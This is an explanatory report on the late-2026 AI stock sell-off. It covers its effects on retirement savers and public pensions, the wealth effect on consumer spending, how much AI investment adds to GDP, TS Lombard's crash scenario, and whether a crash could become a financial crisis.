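Bonds usually offset part of a fall in shares. When AI stocks plunged on 5 November, government bond yields fell and their prices rose. But shares and bonds can also fall together, as they did in 2022 when interest rates rose quickly, and the Federal Reserve was raising rates again in late 2026. Apollo's *One Factor Driving All Returns*, a note by the investment firm's chief economist, argues that AI increasingly drives bond returns too, because hyperscalers are borrowing more. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells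 alternatives to ordinary shares and bonds, but hyperscalers' borrowing has indeed increased.

### Bloomberg's warnings

Bloomberg warned about Americans' dependence on AI stocks before and after the November sell-off. Advisor Perspectives republished the Bloomberg column *We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky* (2026) on 21 September, two weeks before the market's record. According to the column, the US has become a nation of stock investors over the past 40 years, which has made Americans rich on the whole. It said share prices were now soaring on hopes that AI would make everyone more productive. If AI did not, investors might suffer a "tail risk", an unlikely event that causes a very large loss.

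*32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised a Bloomberg analysis on 6 November, after the sell-off. Bloomberg had reviewed thousands of credit deals and company and regulatory documents. It examined more than 70 pension funds and found that technology companies made up about 44% of their investments in shares, or $610 billion. It also found that ten AI-related companies had produced more than half of the nearly $32 trillion that the S&P 500 had gained since the release of ChatGPT. John Pease of the investment firm GMO told Bloomberg that a burst bubble would hurt many people because so many had invested so much.

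The 44% applies only to the funds' shares, which would total about $1.4 trillion if $610 billion was 44% of them. Pension funds also own bonds, property and private investments. The 44% also covers all technology shares, not just AI shares.

An estimate based on total assets gives a much lower percentage. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports an analysis released on 4 November by the Equable Institute, a pension research group. It found that state and local pension funds had between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion in assets. The dollar amounts are close to Bloomberg's, but this may be partly coincidence because the two analyses covered different sets of funds and companies.

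凤凰网 also concludes that almost every American with a retirement account owns a stake in AI without realising it. The pension fund data cannot show this, because a 401(k) is a separate account with its own investments. The conclusion is probably still right about most 401(k) savers, because target-date and index funds are so common. Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *How to protect your retirement savings if the AI boom fizzles* warns that many savers do not know how much of their 401(k) is in Big Tech.

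### What a crash would cost two savers

The average Fidelity customer with at least $1 million in a 401(k) is 58 years old, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Suppose a 58-year-old has $1 million, with 60% in shares and 70% of those shares in the S&P 500. That puts 42% of the account, or $420,000, in the index. The 30-year-old from the earlier example has saved $40,000, with 80% in shares and 70% of those shares in the S&P 500.

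The table shows what each would lose if the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 lost half their value and the other 490 did not move, and what each would lose if the other 490 also fell 20%. Both cases assume that everything outside the S&P 500 keeps its value.

| | 58-year-old | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Account | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| In the S&P 500 | $420,000 (42%) | $22,400 (56%) |
| In the ten largest companies | $163,800 | $8,736 |
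| Loss if the top ten halve | $81,900 (8.2%) | $4,368 (10.9%) |
| Further loss if the rest fall 20% | $51,240 | $2,733 |
| Total loss | $133,140 (13.3%) | $7,101 (17.8%) |

The actual fall was much smaller. If the 58-year-old had $420,000 in the S&P 500 at its record on 6 October, that holding was down about $49,000 on 20 November. By 4 December the loss had narrowed to about $28,000, or 2.8% of the whole account.

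A real crash could also do more damage than the table shows. The 58-year-old has another $180,000 in foreign shares and smaller US companies. If these fell 20%, the total loss would rise to about $169,000, or 17%. Gains on the $400,000 in bonds might offset some of that loss.

The younger saver loses a larger percentage but can replace the money much sooner. Her $7,101 loss equals about 14 months of contributions at $500 a month. If the 58-year-old saves $20,000 a year, replacing the $133,140 from contributions would take more than six and a half years, until almost age 65.

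### Sequence-of-returns risk

Someone who is still saving can wait for share prices to recover, but a retiree may have to sell at low prices to pay for food and housing, and will miss the gains on those shares if prices recover. Financial planners call the danger of poor returns early in retirement sequence-of-returns risk.

Suppose two people each retire with $1 million and withdraw $50,000 at the end of every year. One loses 30% in the first year and 10% in the second, then gains 10% in each of the next eight. The other has the same returns in reverse order, so the losses come in the last two years. Both have an average annual return of 4%.

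| End of year | Losses come early | Losses come late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $650,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 2 | $535,000 | $1,105,000 |
| 8 | $562,000 | $1,571,800 |
| 10 | $575,000 | $905,200 |

Without withdrawals, both would have finished with about $1.35 million, because the order in which returns are multiplied doesn't change the result. With withdrawals, the retiree with early losses ends up $330,000 poorer.

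The gap arises because the retiree with the early loss has to sell more shares. If a share in the fund cost $1 at the start, it costs $0.70 after the early loss and $1.10 after the early gain. Raising $50,000 takes about 71,400 shares at the lower price and 45,500 at the higher one. After two bad years, the account is also so much smaller that the $50,000 withdrawal takes almost all of the 10% gain, and the balance barely grows for the rest of the decade.

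A crash in AI stocks is therefore most dangerous for people who have just retired or are about to. The 58-year-old with $1 million has a few years before withdrawals begin, unless they also lose their job because of the crash and have to start early.

### Pensions that promise a fixed benefit

Few private-sector workers in the US still earn a fixed pension, but most teachers, police officers and other state and local employees do. Suppose a teacher's pension pays 2% of her final salary for each year of service. After 30 years, with a final salary of $70,000, she receives $42,000 a year even if Nvidia's shares halve. The pension fund bears the loss, which widens the gap between its assets and the benefits it owes.

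Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) found that 253 of the largest public pension systems had 85% of the money they needed and were already $1.13 trillion short. If their AI holdings were the size Equable estimated in November and lost half their value, the shortfall would grow by between $289 billion and $353 billion, reaching $1.42 trillion to $1.48 trillion. The systems would then have about 80% or 81% of the money they needed. The loss would more than cancel the previous year's $210 billion improvement.

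Taxpayers and users of public services would bear the loss first. Anthony Randazzo, Equable's executive director, told John that higher pension costs force governments to raise more money or cut services such as schools. Employer contributions were already a record 31.83% of payroll. Members could lose later if governments reduced future benefits or stopped raising pensions with the cost of living. A fixed benefit therefore protects a retired teacher far better than a 401(k) would, but much of the loss passes to people who may have no pension.

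Nvidia alone is a small part of this risk. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) held about 46 million Nvidia shares at the end of June. If it kept them, their value fell from about $11 billion on 6 October to $5.8 billion on 20 November. If it had kept the 76.4 million shares it owned at the end of 2025, they would have lost $8.7 billion in value.

Equable estimated that state and local pension funds together held $47.3 billion of Nvidia shares, or about 0.7% of their assets. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, estimated that Nvidia made up about 2.5% of the average fund. The estimates may differ because they treat shares held through other funds differently, or because a simple average gives small pension funds as much weight as large ones. Even at 2.5%, Nvidia's 47.5% fall would have cost the average fund about 1.2% of its assets. The greater danger is that many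 other holdings would fall at the same time.

Pension funds have professional managers, but most of their AI exposure was not deliberate. Equable Institute's *The many ways AI will reshape pensions* notes that a fund can acquire this exposure simply by investing in the largest public companies. Randazzo said many trustees did not know their full exposure, and that no obvious strategy would protect their funds from a long downturn. Pension funds can also take credit losses on loans to AI projects.

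### How British savers compare

British employers must enrol most workers in a workplace pension. In the private sector, most people now saving bear the investment risk themselves, as 401(k) savers do, and most stay in the default fund. Cumbo and McDougall reported in the Financial Times (*UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears*) that schemes managing more than £200 billion had moved money from US shares to other regions or bought protection against a price fall. This reduced millions of savers' exposure to a US crash without their having to do anything.

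The reduction in risk may be modest. Suppose a 58-year-old in Britain has 60% of a pension in a fund that tracks a world index, and US stocks make up 60% of that index. The ten largest US companies then make up about 14% of the pension, and if their shares halved in value, the pension would lose about 7%. The American 58-year-old would lose 8.2%, which is close because the American's target-date fund also holds foreign shares.

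If the British scheme cut US stocks from 60% to 50% of its share portfolio, the loss would fall from about 7% to just under 6%, but the scheme would miss part of the gains if US stocks kept rising. A scheme can also buy protection against a fall, but if it buys too early, it may pay for years before it needs the protection.

### Replies to the warnings

Savers have gained a great deal from the same stocks. Even after the November fall, the S&P 500 was just over 50% higher than five years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Fidelity had a record 769,000 401(k) millionaires in June. Their number fell about 2% in the third quarter but was still 15% higher than a year before.

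In the worse of the two crashes in the table above, the S&P 500 would fall about 32% from its record, to roughly 5,340. That would still be more than 10% above its level five years earlier, not counting dividends or inflation. This reply therefore works for people who have owned shares for many years, but it doesn't help someone who began saving in 2026 or moved a large sum into shares near the October record. Steady savers are in between, because they invested much of their money at the higher prices of recent years.

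Another common reply is that savers should ignore short-term swings because they have time to recover, as J. Michael Collins, a professor who studies consumer decisions, told Marketplace in November. McClanahan's firm estimates that the stock market falls by 10% or more about every 16 months, which would make the November correction fairly ordinary. But how often corrections happen is a poor guide to how long the market would take to recover if its largest companies lost half their value.

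On 1 November, the economist Kotlikoff (2026) warned in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* that nothing guarantees a rebound within a saver's lifetime. The Nasdaq Composite took 15 years to regain its March 2000 peak. Japan's Nikkei 225 took 34 years to regain its 1989 peak, so someone who bought at that peak at age 30 was 64 when the index recovered.

But people who keep buying can do much better than the index. In the worse crash, the 30-year-old would pay about 68 cents for S&P 500 shares that used to cost a dollar. If prices stayed there for five years, her $280 a month would buy $16,800 of shares. If prices then returned to their old level, those shares would be worth about $24,600, a gain of $7,800. She would also recover the $7,101 she had lost, so the crash would leave her better off than if prices had never moved. If prices never recovered, she would not make that gain or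 get back the $7,101.

The argument that savers have time to wait out a fall is therefore strong for young people who keep their jobs and go on contributing, if the market recovers before they retire. It is only partly true for the 58-year-old, who may need some of the money within ten years and the rest much later. It can be badly wrong for people who already live on their savings, as the retirement example shows.

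About 96% of Fidelity's savers kept their savings rate the same or raised it in the third quarter. That quarter ended in September, when the market was close to its record, so the figure doesn't measure how many savers cut their contributions or sold shares in November.

Some critics accept that the risk is real but complain that warnings about it are useless. In an October interview with Marketplace, *Got a 401(k)?* (2026), the law professor Patricia McCoy worried about how much of the S&P 500 depended on AI. The trading blogger Duru (2026), in *AI Stocks and Retirement Risk*, objected that she suggested no funds with less exposure to AI and was staying invested herself. She kept three years' worth of cash and the rest in stocks and bonds, which Duru dismissed as generic advice for an older investor.

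McCoy proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission should enforce transparency and consider how companies manage these risks. Savers cannot carry out this policy themselves, and even regulators might struggle to do so. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that people's savings make it politically difficult to do anything that could lower Big Tech's share prices.

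Duru's complaint is fair for a 30-year-old who already has a diversified fund that buys more shares after a fall. Selling out of AI stocks would require her to guess when to sell and when to buy back. Duru had concluded that most AI stocks had peaked and was treating them as short-term trades, which is a poor alternative for most people's retirement savings.

For someone about to retire, McCoy's generic advice is more useful than Duru allows. Suppose the retiree with early losses had kept $150,000 of the $1 million in cash and spent it during the first three years. Even if the cash earned no interest, the balance after ten years would have been about $673,500 instead of $575,000, a gain of nearly $100,000, partly because less money was in the market when it fell and partly because no shares had to be sold at the lowest prices. With the same reserve, the retiree with late losses would have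 ended up with about $870,600 instead of $905,200, a loss of about $35,000. Keeping the reserve does not require predicting when AI stocks will crash.

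## How a crash would affect spending, investment and jobs

A crash in AI stocks could cause a recession even if every borrower repaid its debts. Households would have less wealth and might spend less, and technology companies might build fewer data centres. Both would lower gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. US GDP was about $33 trillion a year in late 2026.

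### How a loss of wealth reduces spending

The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows from a change in household wealth. Economists usually express it in cents per dollar:

change in yearly spending = response per dollar × change in wealth

If the response is 3 cents per dollar lost, households that lose $100 spend about $3 less a year. The response is small because people can spread a loss over many years. The 58-year-old in the earlier example lost $133,140 in the worse of the two crashes. Spread over 33 years, that loss would reduce spending by about $4,000 a year, or 3 cents for each dollar lost.

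Share prices also have to stay down for spending to fall much, because someone who expects them to recover within weeks has little reason to cancel a holiday. At 3 cents per dollar, the $2.5 trillion that the Nasdaq 100 lost on 5 November would reduce spending by $75 billion a year if prices stayed down. That is about 0.3% of US consumption, which was running at about $22.5 trillion a year according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). A lasting loss of $20 trillion would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or 2.7%.

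Consumption grew by about 2% in 2025 after inflation. If it would otherwise grow that fast again, the smaller loss would slow growth to about 1.7%. The larger loss would shrink consumption by about 0.7% if households made the whole cut within a year. Growth could then resume from the lower level. Economist Menzie Chinn, who wrote the Econbrowser post, cautioned that the damage would be much more noticeable if the trend in consumption also weakened.

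These calculations slightly overstate the effect, because foreign investors own some of the shares and would bear part of the loss. By the same method, the November sell-off alone should have had little effect on spending. On 4 December the S&P 500 was 6.7% below its record, a paper loss of roughly $4.6 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar lost, that would lower consumption by about $140 billion a year, or 0.6%.

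### Who owns the shares

The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the richest 1% own about half, according to the Federal Reserve's wealth statistics. Most 401(k) savers own some shares, but their balances are small compared with the wealth of the richest households. Losing $100,000 may not change a millionaire's spending at all, but it would probably force someone with only $100,000 to spend less.

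Suppose the richest tenth own 90% of shares and cut their spending by 2 cents for each dollar they lose, while everyone else cuts theirs by 10 cents. Total spending then falls by 2.8 cents per dollar lost (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10). If the richest tenth owned 95% of shares, it would fall by 2.4 cents, even though neither group had changed its behaviour.

In a 2025 Federal Reserve note that Chinn cites, Beach, Gamber and Moran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the response had weakened. By their estimate, it fell from about 3.4 cents in 2000 to about 2.6 cents in 2019.

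A crash could put people out of work even if they own no shares. Restaurants, hotels and builders depend heavily on well-off customers, and a waiter with no savings could lose their job because those customers eat out less. Baker (2026) noted in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that restaurant spending had grown at an annual rate of 8.8% after inflation.

### Estimates of the response

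The conventional estimate is that households change their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar their shares gain or lose. Its best-known support comes from Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), who compared US counties whose residents owned a lot of shares with counties whose residents owned few. When share prices rose, employment and pay in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, grew faster in the counties with more share wealth. Employment in industries that sell mainly to other places showed no such effect. The economists calculated a response of 3.2 cents.

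Share prices and spending often rise together simply because the economy is doing well. Comparing counties helps because a strong national economy should raise spending in both groups, so a gap between them is better evidence that the shares caused it.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, argued on 17 November that since the pandemic households had raised their yearly spending by only about 1 cent for each extra dollar of share wealth. *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) summarises his evidence that share prices had soared but consumption was not an especially large part of GDP. If share wealth had risen by $20 trillion, a 3-cent response should have added about $600 billion to yearly consumption, nearly 2% of GDP. If households did not spend much more as share prices rose, they have less extra spending to cut when prices fall.

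| Response per dollar | Cut after a $2.5 trillion loss | Cut after a $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $25 billion (0.1% of consumption) | $200 billion (0.9%) |
| 2.6 cents | $65 billion (0.3%) | $520 billion (2.3%) |
| 3 cents | $75 billion (0.3%) | $600 billion (2.7%) |
| 3.4 cents | $85 billion (0.4%) | $680 billion (3.0%) |

Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, accepts that Furman has found a puzzle and suggests that housing explains it. GDP statistics treat buying a home as investment and do not directly count mortgage payments, property taxes or insurance as consumption. A family that used its gains to buy a more expensive house may feel that it has spent the money, although its measured consumption has barely changed. If Baker is right, a crash might hurt home sales more than one would expect from the usual consumption figures.

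Baker also points out that total wages after inflation had grown by only 0.6% over the past year, while consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. He infers that richer households were spending their stock gains, although some people were dipping into savings. The evidence is suggestive, but it compares a year of wages with a single quarter of spending, and households have income besides wages.

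A 2026 estimate by Bigot and Espic also suggests that spending responds more strongly to share wealth. They attribute about half of 2025's 2% consumption growth to share wealth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026). Half of that growth was about $200 billion. If households spend 3 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth, that would require a gain of about $7 trillion, which is plausible for a strong year. If they spend 1 cent, it would require $20 trillion.

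The county study separates the effect of share prices from the state of the economy better than Furman's comparison does, but its data predate the pandemic. Three cents is therefore a reasonable figure for a crash scenario, though 1 cent is a serious possibility.

In September, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reached the more worrying conclusion that total consumption had become more responsive to stock wealth over time. The paper combined data on household wealth, shareholdings and the change in consumption per dollar of stock wealth to model falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500. The projected cuts in consumption were large by historical standards.

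A crash can reduce total spending by more than past crashes did even if households cut spending by less for each dollar they lose, because a 30% fall destroys more dollars when households own more shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, reports that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that household exposure to shares had more than doubled relative to income since 2010. If share wealth doubled relative to income while the cut in spending per dollar lost fell from 3.4 to 2.6 cents, the same percentage fall in prices would reduce spending by about 50% more, relative to income. The BIS also warned that consumption could fall more sharply than after past crashes.

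### How much AI investment adds to the economy

Falling share prices can also hold back business investment, as Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) noted. A company raises less money from selling new shares when its share price has fallen. Investors who have lost faith in AI may press managers to stop spending on it.

US technology companies were spending about $1 trillion a year on AI construction and equipment in October, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026), a Chinese account of research by the firm TS Lombard. That equals about 3% of US GDP, although the companies spend some of the money abroad. The BIS gave a lower estimate, just over $1 trillion over two years (2025 and 2026), but it counted only the five largest hyperscalers.

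Companies' announced plans can make the boom look even bigger. Bivens warned in *AI briefing* that such plans often cover several years and include spending that merely replaces other computer purchases. That older briefing, from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, estimated that AI added about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth, far less than technology investment added in the late 1990s.

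The boom had grown by the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. These figures come from the government's first estimate, which put GDP growth at 3.4%. On 25 November, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised that to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had first estimated.

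Much of the equipment came from abroad, so it added little to US production. GDP is calculated as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a hyperscaler builds a $10 billion data centre, spending $6 billion on imported chips and servers and $4 billion on American builders, electricians and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If the hyperscaler cancels the project, GDP is $4 billion lower than it would have been, and foreign suppliers lose $6 billion in sales.

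GDP counts imported AI equipment as investment or as an increase in inventories, then subtracts it as imports so that only domestic production remains. Analysts at the Russian firm Эйлер estimated that this subtraction took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) concluded from this that AI investment was holding back the US economy, which is misleading because the estimate leaves out the matching additions to investment and inventories.

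Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero. Using the first GDP estimate, James Hamilton had written in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment made a big contribution, but that imports made its net effect more modest.

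A halt to AI investment would still do more damage than a net contribution of zero suggests. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers. When an electrician loses a job on a building site, nearby shops lose sales. Imports of AI equipment may also have been unusually high in the third quarter because companies were buying ahead of a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that took effect on 4 December.

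### What a halt would remove

If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI and half of it went to imports, a complete halt would reduce GDP by $500 billion, or 1.5%. The loss would be 1% if two-thirds went to imports, and 2% if one-third did. A complete halt is unlikely, because hyperscalers would still need to finish some projects and replace old chips. Cutting AI spending in half would reduce GDP by half as much.

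GDP growth can slow before AI spending falls. If annual AI spending on American goods and services rises from $400 billion to $500 billion, it adds $100 billion to GDP that year. If spending stays at $500 billion in the second year, it adds nothing more. If it falls back to $400 billion in the third, it subtracts $100 billion.

Some of the workers and materials could move to other projects. Baker argues that AI is taking construction workers and chips away from other businesses. Investment in buildings other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Computer prices were rising at a rate of 13.1% after decades of decline. An end to the AI boom would make workers easier to hire and computers cheaper, which would help other companies expand.

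That shift would take time and would depend on other companies wanting to expand during a crash. An electrician in rural Texas cannot immediately take a job on a block of flats in Boston. So the other investment might come only after many people had lost their jobs.

Whether a crash would reduce demand more through household spending or data-centre construction depends mainly on how much households cut back when they lose wealth. If they spent 3 cents less for each dollar of a $20 trillion loss, the $600 billion cut would be somewhat larger than the $500 billion lost from a complete halt to AI construction, assuming half of construction spending goes on imports. If they spent 1 cent less, the cut would be only $200 billion. In either case, GDP would fall by less than the full cut in household spending, because some of the goods households stopped buying would have been imports.

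Baker thinks a 30% fall in share prices and a collapse in AI investment would almost certainly cause a recession. He estimates the fall would destroy $24 trillion of stock wealth and cut consumption by $720 billion a year, a little over 2% of GDP.

### TS Lombard's crash scenario

Dario Perkins of TS Lombard published a scenario on 22 October in which a $20 trillion loss leads to only a mild recession. He assumes that the AI boom lasts until early 2028, by which time technology investment has risen by about 3 percentage points of GDP since 2023.

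Perkins considers six possible triggers that could then make investors doubt the boom, including disappointing AI revenue, problems with debt, a slump in chip demand and a serious safety incident. He says AI companies would need $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to justify current investment, around 14 times as much as they earn now. Even if spending kept rising, slower growth could put companies that depend on it under financial pressure.

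If technology stocks fell 40% and other stocks fell 20%, the whole US stock market would fall 28% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%), because technology makes up about 40% of its value. Investors would lose about $20 trillion. The 28% fall is close to the 30% that Perkins gives for the S&P 500.

Companies then reverse the entire 3-point rise in technology investment. Because they also import less equipment, GDP ends up only about 2% lower than it would have been. The International Monetary Fund's latest economic outlook contained almost the same estimate, according to 华尔街见闻.

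The boom has created about 500,000 jobs, and Perkins expects that number to reach 800,000 by the end of 2027. If all of them disappeared, the unemployment rate would rise by about half a percentage point.

He compares the result to the recessions of 1990 and 2001 and expects it to stay mild for three reasons. Households and companies have borrowed much less than they had before 2008, so he expects few lenders to fail. The Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates. Lower rates would help poorer households and the housing market, both of which high rates have held back. *AI泡沫破裂有多恐怖？* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that he also expects the large hyperscalers to survive and most of the credit losses to fall on weaker companies such as CoreWeave.

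The scenario may be too optimistic about household spending. A fall in investment of 3% of GDP, partly offset by lower imports, could produce the 2% loss of GDP without any cut in consumption. If Perkins's figure does leave out the wealth effect, and households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, the loss would grow by $600 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The total would be nearly 4%, before counting any help from lower interest rates. A cut of 1 cent per dollar would add only 0.6%.

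The half-point rise in unemployment is also a minimum. It covers jobs tied to data centre construction and excludes the effect of weaker business confidence. The 800,000 figure doesn't include jobs lost when restaurants close because their customers have lost money, or the effect of software companies that stop hiring.

Perkins bases his argument about healthy finances on conditions in 2026, but the crash in his scenario happens in 2028. He expects AI companies to issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027 alone, so borrowers could be weaker by the time of the crash. The scenario would also be too mild if high inflation delayed interest-rate cuts, or if lenders failed and sound companies could no longer borrow.

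Perkins considers automation the largest remaining danger. A crash might push companies to replace workers with AI to save money, and employment could then stay low even after production recovered. He argues that companies adopted much internet-related automation during the 2009 recession rather than in the boom before it.

The scenario could also be too pessimistic. It reverses all the growth in technology investment since 2023, but some of that investment serves customers who already pay for computing. The hyperscalers also have profitable businesses outside AI and could keep building, but at a slower pace.

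### Whether the losses would last

The wealth effect and the fall in investment both depend on whether investors have overvalued AI companies. If they have, prices could stay low for years, but otherwise prices may recover before households and companies change their plans much.

Furman discussed this with Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden. They recorded the conversation on 12 November, the day the S&P 500 began its second decline, and Krugman published it two days later in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026).

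Bernstein was the most confident of the three that AI was a bubble, though he called it only "probably a bubble". He and Ryan Cummings had found a large gap between what AI companies were spending and what they could plausibly earn. He had become more worried since 2025 because companies that used to pay for construction from their own cash were now borrowing. He still expected AI to make workers much more productive, but even a useful technology can attract too much investment.

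Furman said he took different sides of the argument on different days. His case for a bubble was that customers can easily switch between AI models, so no company may be able to keep its profits high. As models improve, many customers may also find that an older one is good enough. Google and Facebook, by contrast, benefited from markets in which almost everyone used the same service.

But Furman distrusted his ability to spot bubbles. He had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors despite making far fewer cars. Its shares had since risen by about 2,000%. He also argued that even a small chance of one AI company becoming enormously profitable could justify a very high price today. He kept his savings in a fund that owns shares around the world.

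Krugman was also unsure. The scale of investment reminded him of the dot-com boom, when the technology proved important but the biggest spenders captured little of the gain. But he did not see the popular enthusiasm of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports. Established companies were paying for most of the construction, though their cash flow no longer covered it.

Bernstein and Furman differ more clearly on what a crash would do to spending. Bernstein named the wealth effect as a main worry in an October interview (Connecticut Public, 2025). Furman's 1-cent estimate is about a third of the conventional figure for that effect. AI could therefore be a bubble, as Bernstein believes, and still have little effect on consumers if it burst, as Furman expects.

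### What happened after 2000

The dot-com crash is the closest precedent for TS Lombard's scenario. The S&P 500 fell by about half between March 2000 and October 2002, and the Nasdaq Composite by 78%. Investors lost roughly $7 trillion. Beach, Gamber and Moran estimate that in 2000 consumption changed by 3.4 cents for each dollar change in wealth. At that rate, the loss would have cut consumption by about $240 billion a year, or 3.5%.

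Consumption grew by about 2.5% after inflation in both 2001 and 2002, despite the dot-com crash. A wealth effect may still have slowed that growth, because tax cuts, much lower interest rates and rising house prices all supported spending at the time. Perkins expects lower interest rates to help again, but the housing boom that followed the dot-com crash ended in a much worse crash.

Business investment fell by about 2% in 2001 and 7% in 2002, as companies that had bought too many computers and too much telephone equipment stopped buying more. The recession lasted only from March to November 2001, and GDP still grew by about 1% that year.

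Households now have more at stake in the stock market than they did in 2000. Shares made up about 31% of their net worth in early November 2026, compared with 26% in 2000, according to Econbrowser. But the value of their shares had risen less in the run-up, by a little over 40% after inflation, compared with 60% before the 2000 peak.

Workers suffered long after the 2001 recession ended. Unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003, and the US lost about 2.7 million jobs. Employment did not return to its previous peak until early 2005. After the housing crash later that decade, unemployment rose by more than five percentage points. Bernstein attributes the larger increase to the shutdown of global credit markets.

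## The argument that an AI crash would become a financial crisis

A financial crisis is a breakdown in which lenders fail or stop lending, so even sound borrowers lose access to credit. Suppose a profitable bakery chain has a $5 million loan due in March, which it would normally repay by taking out a new one. In a financial crisis it cannot find a lender, so it has to close shops and lay off staff, though customers are still buying its bread.

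A stock market crash is a large, fast fall in share prices. A recession is a fall in production and employment across the economy that lasts more than a few months. Either can happen while lenders keep lending.

### How the definition applies to 1987, 2000 and 2008

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell 20.5%, more than five times as much as on 20 November 2026. Some brokers struggled to pay for that day's trades, and the Federal Reserve publicly promised to supply cash. But no large bank failed because of the crash, companies kept borrowing, and the next US recession did not begin until July 1990.

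The dot-com crash that began in 2000 destroyed far more wealth and came with a recession, but it showed that lenders can lose a lot of money without a financial crisis. Credit losses were large because telephone companies had borrowed heavily to build networks that few customers needed yet. WorldCom, one of the biggest, went bankrupt in 2002 owing more than $30 billion. But only about 20 US banks failed from 2000 to 2003, none of them large, and most households and companies could still borrow.

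In 2008 the losses began with mortgages. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had only about $3 of its own money for every $100 of assets, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets could make it insolvent. After it failed on 15 September, banks became afraid to lend to each other, and sound companies struggled to raise cash even to pay wages. *Is AI a bubble that might burst?* (Magnusson, 2026) compares the effect on the financial system to a near cardiac arrest.

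| Period | Fall in the S&P 500 | US recession | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 34% | None until 1990 | No |
| 2000–2002 | 49% | Mild | No |
| 2007–2009 | 57% | Severe | Yes |

The size of the fall does not explain the difference. On the last trading day before Lehman's bankruptcy, the S&P 500 was only 20% below its peak. It then fell 46% from that level, so most of the crash came after the credit system had begun to break down.

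More recently, cryptocurrencies crashed without causing a financial crisis. Their combined value briefly reached $3 trillion in November 2021 and fell by about three-quarters over the next year. Several crypto companies failed, including the exchange FTX, but the wider financial system was almost unharmed.

### The premises of the argument

People who fear a financial crisis generally rely on four premises:

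1. AI assets cost more than their future profits will justify.
2. A large fall in their prices is likely.
3. Borrowed money stands behind these assets.
4. The lenders depend on one another, and have too little capital or stable funding to absorb the losses.

People who make this argument conclude that a fall in AI stocks would cut off credit to the rest of the economy. A lender's capital is its own money, which absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. Its funding is stable if they cannot quickly ask for their money back.

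Someone can find every premise plausible and still think a crisis unlikely. If a reader gives the first premise an 80% chance, each later one 80% if the earlier ones hold, and the conclusion 80% if all four hold, the chance of a crisis by this route is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A crisis could also start in other ways. For example, a data-centre company could default while AI stocks were still expensive, just as mortgage borrowers were defaulting in early 2007 while the stock market was still rising.

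### Whether AI assets cost too much

Share prices imply how fast investors expect profits to grow. *Progress and peril*, the opening chapter of the BIS's June 2026 annual report, estimated this implied growth for the largest companies and found it well above recent historical levels. It was often higher than some technology companies had achieved even when they were young.

Small shortfalls in growth matter when investors pay for many years of it. Profits that grow 20% a year are 6.2 times as large after ten years, while profits that grow 15% a year are four times as large. If an investor paid for 20% growth and got 15%, the company's profit after ten years would be about a third lower than expected, even though it had grown quickly.

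Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, made a broader case in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October, a week after the market's record high. He looks for four excesses to identify a bubble: prices are too high, too many people own the asset, companies invest too much, and borrowers take on too much debt. He finds all four in AI. He also cites a 2018 study by researchers in Texas and Belgium, which found that each of the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries had produced a stock market bubble.

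The usual objection is that AI companies have real customers. Sharma reports that about 30% of Americans use AI, and that AI companies earn three times as much revenue as internet, cloud and mobile companies did at a similar stage. He replies that other sources inflate profits. Technology companies invest in AI developers that then buy their services. The US government also runs a deficit of more than 6% of GDP, and the money it spends beyond its tax revenue becomes income for others, including companies. He calculates that deficits support more than half of all corporate profits.

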